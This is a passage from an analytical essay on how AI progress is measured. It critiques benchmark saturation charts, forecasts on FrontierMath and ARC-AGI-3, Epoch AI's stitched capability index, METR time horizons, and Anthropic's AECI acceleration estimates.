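Between the first and second rows, n falls from 25 to 16 because models have solved five tests and another four, from 2025, are only a year old. Those four drop out of the calculation without counting as solved. The average solving time is the sum of the shares still unsolved at the start of each year, 1 + 0.8 + 0.6 + 0.4 + 0.2 = 3 years.

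This estimate pools all the tests, so it can't show whether solving times have changed. To find out, a researcher has to compare tests from different release years at the same age. In the example, models solve 20% of the tests within a year of release, whatever the release year. If that share were higher for later release years, it would be evidence that models were solving newer tests faster.

Survival analysis also assumes that benchmarks drop out for reasons unrelated to how soon models would have solved them, which is doubtful. *Mapping global dynamics of benchmark creation and saturation in artificial intelligence* (2022) covers 3,765 benchmarks, of which only 1,935 had results from three or more dates. If researchers tend to abandon benchmarks on which models make little progress, even a survival analysis will underestimate how long benchmarks take to solve.

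### Checking published evidence

The best-known chart of this kind comes from *Dynabench* (2021), which introduced a platform for continually updated tests. According to the paper, models used to take decades to pass human performance on a benchmark but now routinely do so "within just a few years". The chart covers six popular benchmarks: MNIST (handwritten digits), Switchboard (telephone speech), ImageNet, two versions of SQuAD (reading comprehension) and GLUE (language understanding). Each line starts at −1, which marks the first recorded performance, and 0 marks human performance.

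The chart does have the flaw, since it contains no unsolved benchmarks. Models had reached the human level on all six by 2021. GLUE and the second version of SQuAD came out in 2018, so they could appear as solved only if models reached that level within three years.

The choice of popular benchmarks, unlike right-censoring, might explain why models took so long to solve MNIST and Switchboard, which date from the 1990s. A 1990s test that models had solved within a year would probably not have been famous enough in 2021 to be on the chart. The old tests on the chart are therefore likely to be ones that took a long time to solve. Recent tests must have been solved quickly to be included, because the chart only shows solved benchmarks. Solving times may really have shortened, but we can't tell by how much from six benchmarks chosen this way.

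In 2023, the company Contextual AI published an updated version, *Plotting Progress in AI*, by some of the same researchers. It partly corrected the flaw by adding newer language benchmarks, including BIG-Bench Hard, on which models were still below human level. It also weakened the case for steady acceleration. Models had saturated GLUE within a year and its successor SuperGLUE even sooner, but the curves for the harder benchmarks that followed were slightly less steep. The update still concluded that models were solving new benchmarks much faster than they had before the recent boom in AI.

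The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) used the same data in a chart running to 2024, with MMLU, BIG-bench and GPQA added. Its caption makes a more modest claim, that models went from poor to superhuman performance in a short time on "some recent benchmarks", which can be true whatever happened on the others. Margondai and colleagues are similarly careful when they estimate that models take one to two years to go from well below expert level to matching it "where crossings happen". The estimate leaves out unsolved tests, which they describe separately, so it doesn't show how long a typical new test will last.

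Deveci and Ataman did count unsolved benchmarks. Models had solved 27 of their 52 benchmarks, meaning they had scored at least 80%. Of the other 25, 15 came from 2025 and eight from 2024, which they took as a sign of "rapid saturation". But unsolved benchmarks are usually recent even if the speed at which models solve them never changes. In the worked example, seven of the ten unsolved benchmarks come from the last two years. Deveci and Ataman also write that models had surpassed nearly all benchmarks from before 2025, but by their own figures, ten out of at most 37 remained unsolved.

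*How Much Has Embodied AI Progressed?* (Yang, Goh and colleagues, 2026) shows how progress in robotics can speed up without benchmarks saturating sooner. The study puts 44 robot-control models and the tasks from four benchmarks on one scale. It counts a benchmark as saturated when the best model's expected success rate is at least 50% on 90% of the benchmark's tasks.

| Benchmark | Released | Months until saturated |
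|---|---|---|
| LIBERO | June 2023 | at most 12 |
| SimplerEnv, Google Robot tasks | May 2024 | 7 |
| SimplerEnv, WidowX tasks | May 2024 | 21 |
| RoboTwin 2.0, fixed scenes | June 2025 | 0 |
| RoboTwin 2.0, randomised scenes | June 2025 | 16 |
| RoboDojo | July 2026 | about 14 (forecast) |

Yang and colleagues keep the unsolved benchmark, RoboDojo, in their chart and forecast that models will saturate it between April 2027 and January 2028 (95% confidence interval). Benchmark lifetimes show no clear downward trend, although the best model has improved about ten times as fast since June 2026 as before. One reason is that the benchmarks became much harder. A model's odds of success are about 1,200 times lower on a typical RoboDojo task than on a typical LIBERO task.

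The forecast date depends on the recent pace continuing, and the date may already be too late. Yang and colleagues note that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, a general-purpose model they left out of the calculation, scored 65% on RoboDojo, against 42% for the best model they included.

### A fast rise on ARC-AGI-3

Some new benchmarks are solved quickly. ARC-AGI-3, from the non-profit ARC Prize Foundation, puts a model into small turn-based games without telling it the rules or the goal. The score depends partly on how many actions the model needs compared with people, who can solve all the games. At its launch in March 2026, the best models scored under 1%. Around the beginning of June the record was still only 1.5%, according to ARC Prize's *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3*.

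Three months later, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on the standard setup and 99.9% on an adapted one, as reported in ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. In November its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, scored 70.3% on the standard setup and 100% on the adapted one. Faisal (2026) also reports the 100% score in *ARC Prize 2026*.

The standard setup gives models from every developer the same simple interface, and a model has to choose which notes to carry forward as it plays. The adapted setup also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) showed that these two features tripled the score of an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol.

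The rise from under 1% to 100% therefore reflects both better models and a more favourable setup. The rise to 70.3% is a fairer measure of improvement in the models, but an imperfect one, because ARC Prize revised the standard prompt around June to encourage models more explicitly to carry information forward. Still, a rise of nearly 70 points in eight months is far too large to attribute to testing conditions alone.

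The setup also determines how long a benchmark takes to solve. With the adapted setup, models solved ARC-AGI-3 in less than six months. On the standard setup, GPT-6.2 Astra still had almost 30 points to gain after eight months. A chart of solving times could therefore include ARC-AGI-3 as one of the fastest benchmarks ever solved or leave it out as unsolved.

The record in June was 1.5%, which gave little indication of later results, because models that score near zero on a test may be months or years from solving it.

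### Forecasts for FrontierMath

Low scores on a hard test can also mislead people about how fast the scores will rise. In August 2025 the writer Benjamin Todd joined a forecasting panel and predicted that the best score on FrontierMath would reach 32% by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030. He was more optimistic than most of the panel. The best score was already 40% at the end of 2025 and reached 94% by September 2026, as Todd (2026) recounts in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. That month, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reported 98% on the benchmark's hardest tier.

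Todd gives two main reasons for his mistake. He wasn't sure the faster progress since 2024 would continue, so he often picked a number between the old trend and the new one. He also hadn't fully appreciated that a rise from 2% to 4% is about as large an improvement as a rise from 10% to 20%. This matches the score curve, where going from 2% to 4% takes about 0.7/α units of capability and going from 10% to 20% about 0.8/α, while going from 10% to 12% takes only 0.2/α. Someone who sees a score rise by two points and expects another two points next time will therefore forecast far too little progress.

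Faulty questions made the remaining distance look longer than it was. Epoch AI estimated that 43% of the old problems had errors, so a score of 40% was about 70% of the attainable maximum. On the score curve, going from 70% to 94% takes 1.9/α units, whereas going from 40% to 94% would take 3.2/α. By this rough calculation, about two-fifths of the apparent improvement in 2026 came from correcting the test. The forecast was still wrong, since the best score had passed 32% before the correction.

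Other forecasters did much better on the same benchmark. In Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?*, the median forecast for the end of 2025 was 40%, and the result was 40.7%. OpenAI's o3 had recently raised the best score from 2% to 24%, which may have alerted forecasters to how quickly scores could rise. The same forecasters underestimated progress on Cybench, a cybersecurity test, predicting 62% when the result was 82%.

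Todd came closer with a measure that has no maximum score. He predicted that METR's time horizon at an 80% success rate would reach six hours by the end of 2026, while most forecasters expected three. Models reached three hours in April, and in October Todd's prediction seemed on track. Most forecasters therefore underestimated progress on a measure without a percentage scale, too.

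## Putting different benchmarks on one scale

Stitching estimates the capability of every model and the difficulty of every benchmark together, from whatever scores exist. This lets researchers compare two models that have no benchmark in common, through other models that were tested on both old and new benchmarks.

### Linking two models through a third

Suppose an early model was scored only on an old test, a late model only on a new one, and a third model, released between them, on both. To keep the arithmetic simple, assume both tests have a slope of 1 and set the old test's difficulty at zero.

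| Model | Score on old test | Score on new test | Estimated capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 27% | not tested | −1 |
| Middle | 88% | 12% | 2 |
| Late | not tested | 73% | 5 |

Set the first test's difficulty at 0. On the score curve, the early model's 27% puts it one unit below that, at −1, and the middle model's 88% puts it two units above, at 2. The middle model scored only 12% on the new test, so that test is two units above the model, at 4. The late model scored 73% on the new test, which puts it one unit above that test, at 5. The early and late models are therefore six units apart, although they never took the same test.

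This result depends heavily on the middle model's score on the new test. If bad luck or a weakness in the test's subject had cut that score from 12% to 5%, the test would seem nearly one unit harder. The late model would seem nearly one unit more capable, even though its own score was the same.

The result also depends on the slopes. If the new test had a slope of 2, the middle model's 12% would put its capability only one unit below the test's difficulty, and the gap between the early and late models would shrink from 6 units to 4.5. The slope can't be determined from one linking model, but it could be from two. For example, a second model that scored 95% on the old test, which puts its capability at 3, should score 27% on the new test if the slope is 1 and 50% if it is 2. Stitching therefore needs many models that were tested on several of the same benchmarks.

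### Fitting the scale

Ho and colleagues had 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the 6,802 scores there would have been if every model had been tested on every benchmark. They dropped models with scores on three benchmarks or fewer. Some scores came from Epoch AI's own tests, which use a consistent setup, and others came from outside sources, where the setup often varied from model to model.

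Each model has one unknown number, its capability, and each benchmark has two, its difficulty and its slope. The fitting program starts with every capability and difficulty at 0 and every slope at 1. It uses the score curve to predict all 1,324 scores, then adjusts the numbers to minimize the sum of the squared errors.

The program also adds a small penalty for large values, a technique called regularization. Without the penalty, the estimated difficulty of a benchmark on which every model scored zero would be infinite, because raising the difficulty would always bring the predicted scores closer to zero.

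Even a perfect set of scores would not determine the scale's zero or the size of its unit. The curve depends only on α(C − D), so predictions stay the same if we add the same number to every capability and difficulty, or if we halve every capability and difficulty and double every slope. Celsius and Fahrenheit likewise have different zeros and different sizes of degree.

Ho and colleagues settled both matters by giving WinoGrande, the test of common sense, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. That left 253 numbers to estimate (179 capabilities, 38 difficulties and 38 slopes, minus the two fixed values), or about one for every five scores. GPT-5's capability of 2.65 puts it 2.65 units above the midpoint of WinoGrande's score curve.

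The fit uses no release dates, but the capability of the best models still rose in a fairly straight line from 2023, by 0.55 units a year (95% confidence interval 0.45 to 0.67). A year's gain is about the difference between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. The ten best models were within about 0.2 units of one another, or less than five months of progress at that rate.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The ECI, the regularly updated version of this scale, now uses a Bayesian model, according to Epoch AI's *Methodology*. The new model gives a range of plausible values for each capability instead of a single best one. Epoch AI publishes the average of that range and a 90% interval around it. The new model also estimates how noisy each benchmark is.

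Epoch AI now fixes the scale by setting Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. These two scores have no intervals because they are set by definition, and every other model's interval describes its position relative to them. Epoch AI puts GPT-4 at 126.2 (interval 120.8 to 130.1) and Claude Fable 5, from June 2026, at 162.5 (interval 159.3 to 165.8).

Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks* listed 59 benchmarks and 264 models in September 2026. The 59 include the old and corrected versions of FrontierMath as separate entries.

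| Source of the scores | Benchmarks | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI's own tests | 13 | FrontierMath, GPQA Diamond, MATH Level 5, SWE-bench Verified, chess puzzles |
| Outside leaderboards | 32 | ARC-AGI-1, ARC-AGI-2, Humanity's Last Exam, GeoBench, OSWorld, Terminal-Bench 2.0, WeirdML |
| Developers' reports | 14 | MMLU, BIG-Bench Hard, GSM8K, HellaSwag, SuperGLUE, WinoGrande |

Before the fit, Epoch AI adjusts the scores for guessing and for known errors in the tests. If a model has scores on both the old and the corrected version of FrontierMath, it uses only the score from the corrected version.

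A model needs at least four benchmark scores to get an ECI value. The current method also requires four of the model's adjusted scores to be between 10% and 90%. A model that qualifies keeps all its scores, including those outside this range. Epoch AI leaves out models from before 2023 because they have too few scores, so GPT-3 has no value on the regular index.

When a model has several scores on one benchmark, for example at different levels of reasoning effort, Epoch AI uses the highest. This makes sense for measuring a model's best performance, but it adds a little selection bias. If four settings were equally good and each score had a standard error of three points, the best of the four would be about three points too high on average. GPT-4 had no effort settings, so the practice may slightly favour newer models.

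### Problems that stitching solves

Stitching largely solves the problem of headroom. Harder tests can still give an accurate capability estimate for a model near the top of MMLU, and MMLU remains useful for placing weaker models. No model has to take every test, as long as results from enough other models link the tests it took to the rest.

Stitching also corrects for differences in slope, which make raw gains hard to compare. Epoch AI gives the example of WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks, and the first ARC-AGI puzzles. Both have a difficulty of 145.4 on the ECI scale, but their slopes are 0.08 and 0.21. A model that improves from 145 to 150 should gain 10 percentage points on WeirdML and 24 on ARC-AGI. The raw gain on ARC-AGI is more than twice as large, but both gains correspond to the same five-point improvement on the ECI scale.

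Choosing tests that the earlier model failed inflates the measured gain less on a stitched scale than in a comparison of percentage points. The fit accounts for each test's difficulty, so difficulty alone does not inflate the gain.

### Problems that remain

Someone still has to choose the pool of benchmarks. Epoch AI looks for benchmarks that are diverse, economically valuable, unsaturated and widely used. The last two criteria resemble the ones it used in its GPT comparison.

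The fit can correct for how difficult these tests are but not for which subjects they cover. Ho and colleagues say their pool probably leans towards areas such as mathematics and reasoning, so unusually fast progress in those areas would inflate the scale. The fit also cannot separate score gains due to greater capability from those due to practice at the kind of task in the test.

Selective reporting is another risk, particularly for older models. For many older benchmarks, Epoch AI took scores from developers' own reports, and it acknowledges that developers may have picked flattering ones. Epoch AI's own tests and independent leaderboards reduce this bias because their results are published whatever the outcome, but few of them cover benchmarks from the GPT-3 era.

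The pool also changes quickly. Epoch AI's *Overview* reported 41 benchmarks in June 2026, and three months later there were 59. Because the fit estimates everything together, a model's ECI can change even if nobody has retested the model.

The difficulty of new benchmarks is also hard to estimate, because nearly every score on them is close to zero. Suppose GPT-5, at 2.65 on the original scale, scores 2% on a new test. That score fits a slope of 1 and a difficulty of about 6.5 as well as it fits a slope of 4 and a difficulty of about 3.6. At a rate of 0.55 units a year, the best models would take seven years to reach 50% in the first case and less than two in the second. Ho and colleagues think their method somewhat overestimates the difficulty of the newest benchmarks for this reason.

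This kind of error can also distort gains. On that test alone, a rise from 2% to 10% would take 1.7 units of capability if the slope were 1, but only 0.4 if it were 4. The slope becomes easier to estimate as more models reach the middle of the curve, so the earliest results on a new test are the least reliable guide to how much models have improved.

A benchmark's weight can also be arbitrary. The fit uses one overall score per benchmark, not answers to individual questions. If a benchmark's makers split it into two of similar difficulty and models took both, it would have about twice the influence, even though the questions and answers were the same. Ho and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest using individual answers where they are available.

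The ECI's list counts FrontierMath's hardest tier separately from the other three, so a model's ability at FrontierMath enters twice. The original least-squares fit gave a score on MMLU, which has roughly 16,000 questions, the same weight as a score on GPQA Diamond, which has 198. The Bayesian version can give less weight to a noisy benchmark, but it cannot detect when two benchmarks are parts of the same one.

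### Measuring difficulty in human time

METR's time horizon is the main alternative. Stitching estimates a test's difficulty from AI models' scores, whereas METR bases difficulty on how long people take to complete a task. For most of its tasks, METR pays skilled professionals, with about five years of relevant experience on average, to attempt them. It then takes the geometric mean of the successful times, so times of one hour and four hours give two hours. For some tasks, it uses experts' estimates instead.

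METR next runs the AI model six times on each task and fits a curve:

probability of success = σ(β(ln h − ln t))

Here t is the time a human takes to do the task, β is the slope, and h is the model's 50% time horizon. With a slope of 1 and a horizon of two hours, a model should succeed on 80% of half-hour tasks and 20% of eight-hour tasks.

This is the same score curve that stitching uses, with ln h as the capability and ln t as the difficulty. But METR measured the difficulties by timing people, so it doesn't need a benchmark such as WinoGrande to fix the scale. Its unit, minutes of human work, also makes sense to people who don't know the tests.

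That familiarity can mislead. METR's professionals come to each task with little background knowledge, so two hours is how long a new employee or freelancer would need, not someone who already knows the project. A model's chance of success also varies between tasks of the same length, so a two-hour horizon doesn't mean an even chance on every two-hour task. Of the tasks that took people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

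Time horizons also depend on which tasks METR chooses. The tasks come from RE-Bench (a set of machine-learning research problems), a larger collection called HCAST, and a set of short software tasks. All are self-contained and have clear success criteria that a computer can check. METR found that models did worse on messier work. After revising the set in January 2026, METR acknowledged that it was important to define which tasks it wanted to measure.

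The time-horizon method also has a problem with headroom, because the tasks used to measure a time horizon have a maximum length even though the horizon itself does not. METR warned that estimates above 16 hours were unreliable with its January task set. It also found that its results became more sensitive to analysis choices as models approached the limits of the set.

Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) updated METR's measurements in November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Some abilities continued to improve exponentially, but models were weaker at tasks that needed judgment. When METR asked models to design new evaluations, its staff considered none of the results useful. The mix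 of checkable and open-ended tasks therefore affects how capable models appear, just as the mix of subjects does on a stitched scale.

Errors in the human times affect the trend less than they affect any single horizon. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that accounting for failed human attempts raised horizons by 28% to 47%, and that a systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would change them by a factor of 2.3. But the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. If every human time is too short by the same factor, every horizon is too, so the ratios between horizons, which determine the doubling time, stay the same. The ratios would change if more skilled people attempted the longer tasks, which ErnestScribbler could not test.

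### How well the two scales agree

Ho and colleagues compared their capability estimates with METR's horizons. They used about 60% of the models in METR's data to fit a straight line from capability to the logarithm of the horizon, and kept the rest to check it. The R² was 0.85, so the line accounted for 85% of the variation in log horizons. Single benchmarks usually did worse, with a median R² of 0.62 among the 18 that had enough data.

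This is some evidence that both methods measure something broader than skill at one test. It is weaker than it looks, because nearly any two measures that rise over the same years will correlate, and these two test similar abilities, especially programming. The current ECI can't provide an independent check, since Epoch AI has added METR's time horizons to its list of benchmarks.

The straight-line relation also explains why the charts look so different. The stitched scale rises steadily, by 0.55 units a year. The formula that Ho and colleagues fitted converts this into a 7.6-fold increase in horizon each year, or a doubling about every four months. The two charts therefore show nearly the same results in different units.

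### Whether equal steps mean equal progress

On an interval scale, a step of a given size represents the same difference anywhere on the scale. Celsius is an example, since a rise from 10 to 20 degrees is the same increase in temperature as a rise from 80 to 90. Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that no existing measure of AI capability has this property, so claims about the size of a leap or the speed of progress lack a firm basis.

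Scores on ordinary benchmarks depend on which tasks the makers happened to include. If 15 of the 100 problems in a test require the same technique, a model that learns it can gain 15 points. On a 100-problem test with two such problems, the same advance would add only two points. Both tests may rank models correctly, but neither measures how much better one model is than another.

Combining many benchmarks into one scale doesn't necessarily remove selection bias. Averaging tends to cancel biases that vary randomly between benchmarks, but not biases they share. Benchmark makers all want tests that separate the current leading models, and many write questions about mathematics and programming. Twenty such benchmarks can agree closely and still provide much less evidence than twenty independent ones.

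Lewis then objects to the choice of an S-shaped logistic curve for the scores, because it determines how many units separate a score of 50% from one of 90%, and another curve would give different distances. Ho and colleagues tried a straight line cut off at 0% and 100%, and it fitted the scores about as well, so the scores give little reason to prefer either curve. A rise from 90% to 95% takes nearly four times as much capability as a rise from 50% to 55% on the logistic curve, but the same amount on the straight line.

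Time horizons have a more natural unit, but Lewis finds that minutes are a poor unit of capability. Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 293 minutes, and its successor, Opus 4.6, had one of 719. Measured in minutes, that update was a bigger advance than all previous progress in AI, a conclusion few people would accept. Counting doublings avoids it, since the update was then worth about 1.3 doublings, but treating each doubling as an equal step also needs a justification.

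In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) found evidence that doublings of the time horizon don't all represent the same increase in difficulty. Using METR's 228 tasks and results for 26 AI systems, Fithian estimated from the data how difficulty for AI rises with the time a task takes humans, whereas METR assumes it rises linearly with the logarithm of that time. Difficulty hardly rose between 2 and 30 minutes, but it rose fairly steadily for shorter and longer tasks. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

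### Uses that need only an ordering

Ho and colleagues reply that many applications don't require an intuitive interpretation of the capability scores. They are right about any question that depends only on which model is better, because stretching one part of the scale and compressing another would change the distances between models but not their order.

Some questions about speed also need only the order. If a company releases a model in January and a rival matches it in July, the rival was six months behind, however the scale's units are spaced. The spacing also doesn't affect how much less computation developers need to reach a level that an earlier model reached. Months and computation are both units from outside the scale.

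Claims that progress has sped up are harder to defend, because steady progress will look like acceleration if a point is easier to gain at the top of a scale than lower down. Ho and colleagues found that the best models' capability rose by about 0.35 units a year until April 2024 and 0.69 a year afterwards. Epoch AI reports that the best ECI score has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models came out in September 2024, against 6 points a year for models without reasoning. EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) reports a more recent estimate of acceleration, based on Anthropic's AECI benchmark scores.

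Sudden changes of pace depend less on the choice of scale than gradual ones do. If progress is measured in g(C), where g is any smooth function that rises with capability C, its rate is g′(C) × dC/dt. Capability is practically the same just before and just after a sudden change, so g′(C) is too, and the ratio of the two rates is the same as if C were measured directly. A smooth distortion of the scale can therefore bend a straight trend gradually, but it can't produce a sharp corner.

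However, the distortion may not be smooth. Lewis suggests that the 2024 acceleration came partly from a change in the tests. Many new benchmarks of multi-step reasoning appeared at about the same time as reasoning models. METR's tasks also change at a similar level of capability, from very short software actions to longer projects. If the later tests separate models more sharply, the trends on both scales could steepen at the same point even if the pace of progress did not change. The evidence for this is suggestive at best, but the possibility means that agreement between the two scales does not strongly confirm a real acceleration.

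### Testing the claim that one leap was twice another

The claim that GPT-5 was nearly twice as big an advance as GPT-4 assumes that equal intervals on the scale represent equal differences in capability. The table expresses Ho and colleagues' capability estimates for the three generations (1.01, 1.62 and 2.61) on four scales. Each scale can give the same predictions about benchmark scores if one rewrites the score curve to match.

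| Scale | GPT-3 to GPT-4 | GPT-4 to GPT-5 | Second leap divided by first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logarithm of capability, ln C | 0.47 | 0.48 | 1.0 |
| Capability, C | 0.61 | 0.99 | 1.6 |
| Exponential of capability, e^C | 2.3 | 8.5 | 3.7 |
| Predicted time horizon, in minutes | 3.6 | 152 | 42 |

All four scales put the models in the same order, but depending on the scale, the second leap is equal to the first, somewhat larger, or 42 times as large. The order alone is therefore not enough to support the claim. The logarithmic scale is an odd choice because its result depends on WinoGrande being at zero, but the scores don't rule it out.

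Fithian's finding can change which leap is larger. On METR's January 2026 tasks, the first leap was 4.5 doublings and the second was 5.9. But the second started from 3.5 minutes, so about three of its doublings fell in the range where tasks hardly get harder for AI. If we exclude doublings between 2 and 30 minutes and count all others equally, the first leap is 3.7 doublings and the second is 2.8. This calculation is rough, because difficulty does rise slightly in that range and may rise at different rates below and above it.

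The ratio of 1.6 has a precise meaning if one accepts the logistic curve. On any benchmark in the pool, an improvement of L units multiplies the odds of success by e^(αL), where α is the benchmark's slope. The log-odds therefore rise 1.6 times as much in the second leap as in the first, whatever the slope. On a test with WinoGrande's slope, for example, the first leap multiplies the odds by about 1.8 and the second by about 2.7. The ratio describes success on this collection of tests. Applying it to AI capability in general requires also assuming that equal changes in log-odds are equal advances in what models can do, and neither the fit nor its agreement with time horizons provides evidence for that assumption.

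## How much the choice of benchmarks changes measured progress

The size of a leap on a stitched scale depends on which benchmarks the scale combines. Researchers can test how much this choice matters by changing the benchmarks, refitting the scale and comparing the results. Tests published so far have mostly found modest effects, but none could have detected every kind of selection bias.

### Rankings that depend on the tasks

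*The Benchmark Lottery* (2021), by Dehghani, Tay and colleagues, compared methods on several popular collections of tasks and showed that choosing different tasks could change which method ranked first. A method may therefore rank first for reasons other than being better.

An invented example with three methods and three tasks shows how easily this can happen.

| Method | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 | Average of 1 and 2 | Average of 1 and 3 | Average of 2 and 3 |
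|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90 | 60 | 70 | 75 | 80 | 65 |
| B | 80 | 75 | 65 | 77.5 | 72.5 | 70 |
| C | 70 | 70 | 80 | 70 | 75 | 75 |

Every method averages 73.3 over all three tasks. But B has the highest average over tasks 1 and 2, A over tasks 1 and 3, and C over tasks 2 and 3.

Rankings depend this much on the choice of benchmarks only when the models perform similarly. GPT-5 is so far ahead of GPT-4 that almost any selection of suitable tests would rank it higher. For models released years apart, the choice of benchmarks therefore mainly affects the size of the measured difference.

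### Random selections of benchmarks

Ho and colleagues randomly dropped part of their pool of benchmarks, fitted the scale to the rest and calculated how fast the best models had improved. They did this 100 times. The median rate was 0.54 capability units a year, compared with 0.55 for the whole pool, and the 95% interval ran from 0.43 to 0.64.

The result therefore doesn't depend on one or two unusual benchmarks. The choice of benchmarks still has some effect, since the top of the interval is about one and a half times the bottom. Using a benchmark other than WinoGrande to set the scale made very little difference.

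Changing the period had a larger effect. Including the sparse data from before 2023 gave a rate of 0.42 units a year, just below the bottom of that interval, though progress may really have been slower in those years.

An important limitation of random selection is that every selection comes from the same pool. A kind of task that is missing from the pool is missing from all 100 selections, and a subject that dominates the pool will also dominate nearly all of them.

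Suppose an index averages progress on 40 benchmarks. Progress has recently become twice as fast in the subjects that 30 of them test, while its speed has not changed in the subjects that the other 10 test. If both groups had improved equally fast before, the index will show progress speeding up by a factor of 1.75. Dropping a random half of the benchmarks will give a factor between 1.6 and 1.9 about 99% of the time.

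Giving the two groups equal weight would produce a factor of 1.5. A random half of the pool gives them equal weight only if it includes all 10 benchmarks from the smaller group, which happens about once in 4,600 draws. The narrow range from 1.6 to 1.9 would make the index look reliable, even though a reasonable change in the balance of subjects would produce a result outside that range.

### Benchmarks that developers report

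Ho and colleagues also looked for a bias that many benchmarks might share. Developers have reasons to train for the tests they publicise and to publish only their better scores, so models might seem more capable on those tests than on others.

They called a benchmark "optimized-for" if at least one of eight leading developers had publicly reported a score on it. They used only benchmarks from 2024 or later, because the unreported ones tended to be newer and harder. That left nine reported benchmarks: Aider polyglot, Cybench, FrontierMath, LiveBench, Mock AIME, OSWorld, SWE-bench Verified, Terminal-Bench and Video-MME. They compared these with the ten unreported benchmarks on which the most models had been tested.

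The two sets had to share a benchmark for their estimates to be on the same scale. Ho and colleagues added each benchmark in turn to the opposite set and averaged the results. Estimated capability was 0.12 units higher on the reported benchmarks.

The paper describes 0.12 units as a sixth of a year of progress. At its main rate of 0.55 units a year, 0.12 units is just over a fifth of a year, or about 2.6 months. A sixth would be nearly right at 0.69 units a year, the faster rate the paper found after April 2024.

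To test whether chance could explain the difference, they split the benchmarks into two equal sets at random, 100 times for each shared benchmark. The p-value is the proportion of random splits that gave a difference at least as large as the real one. It ranged from 0.1 to 0.37 and averaged 0.22, so the difference was not statistically significant.

With only 19 benchmarks, this is weak evidence of no effect. If the random differences roughly follow a bell curve, an average p-value of 0.22 implies that the observed difference would have needed to be about 0.2 to 0.26 units to reach significance. That is four to six months of progress, so the test could easily have missed a three-month advantage.

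The definition is also crude, because a developer can mention a score once without having trained for the test, or practise on similar tasks without publishing a score. The reported set leans towards programming, computer use and mathematics, whereas the candidates for the unreported set included tests of story writing, visual physics and the computer game Factorio. Some of the 0.12 could therefore reflect which subjects models are good at.

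The test also cannot detect an advantage that all models share. If practice had raised every model's capability on the reported benchmarks by the same amount, the scores would be the same as if those benchmarks were easier by that amount, so the fit would lower its estimates of their difficulty.

Failing to detect an advantage that all the models share equally does little harm here, because it doesn't distort the gains from one model to the next. But an average over all the models can't show whether the advantage grew with each generation, and such growth would inflate the gains.

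### Anthropic's capability index

Developers have begun to use stitched scales to track their own progress. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, which the company released only to selected partners, introduced the Anthropic ECI (AECI). The index uses the same method as Epoch AI's but adds Anthropic's own benchmarks. Anthropic fitted the index to about 300 models, most of them from Epoch AI's public data, and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal.

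Anthropic wanted to know whether its progress had sped up. Its safety policy includes a threshold for AI that speeds up research enough to compress two years of progress into one. The company took the models that had set a new record for Anthropic, fitted a line with one bend to their scores over time, and divided the slope after the bend by the slope before it.

Anthropic tried putting the bend at each of the three models before Mythos Preview. With the same models and scores, progress after the bend was between 1.86 and 4.3 times as fast as before it, depending on which of the three the company chose.

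The range is wide partly because very few models come after the bend. If the bend is at the model just before Mythos Preview, the later slope depends almost entirely on Mythos Preview's score. That score was also uncertain, because most of the benchmarks were too easy for the model. Anthropic concluded for other reasons that AI had not doubled the speed of its research. For example, it had interviewed the people behind the advances, who said the AI models available at the time had given them little help.

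Anthropic ran three checks on the index.

| Check | What it can reveal | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|
| 100 refits, each on a random 80% of the benchmarks | Dependence on a few benchmarks | A bias shared by most of the pool |
| Refits without whole families of benchmarks or groups of models | Dependence on one kind of test or model | Kinds of test that were never in the pool |
| Refits at each past release date, using only the data available then | A tendency for every new model to look like a break in the trend | A bias that was present at every date |

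The refits at past dates are a useful precaution because the newest model has the fewest suitable benchmarks, so its score could come out too high at first and fall once harder tests arrived. Every release would then look like a sudden acceleration when it came out. Anthropic says the result was relatively stable when it removed families of benchmarks or groups of models, but the system card gives no figures for those refits or for the ones at past dates.

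The 80% refits supply the error bars on Anthropic's chart, which are already large. They still understate the uncertainty from choosing benchmarks, because any two refits share most of their data. For a simple average over N independent benchmarks, keeping a random n of them gives this much variation, as a fraction of the variation between entirely new sets of N benchmarks:

√((N − n)/n)

If n is 80% of N, the fraction is √(0.2/0.8), or one half. The error bars should therefore be about twice as long, though this is only a rough guide because the fit is more complicated than an average. Even then, they would cover only the random variation from drawing other benchmarks of the same kind.

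Anthropic named benchmark selection as its greatest uncertainty, acknowledging that another reasonable selection could emphasise or play down Mythos Preview's strengths. It used the benchmarks its staff already tracked, which kept it from choosing tests to suit the result. But Anthropic noted that even this "natural" selection has an effect. A company is likely to track the abilities it is trying hardest to improve.

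The selection changed soon afterwards. *Predicting Opus 4.8's Time Horizon from its AECI* quotes a later system card in which Anthropic says it based Claude Opus 4.8's score on 11 evaluations, compared with 25 for earlier launches. One model's score can therefore rest on far fewer tests than the hundreds in the index. All the values on the new chart had shifted slightly, which the article attributes to the smaller set of evaluations.

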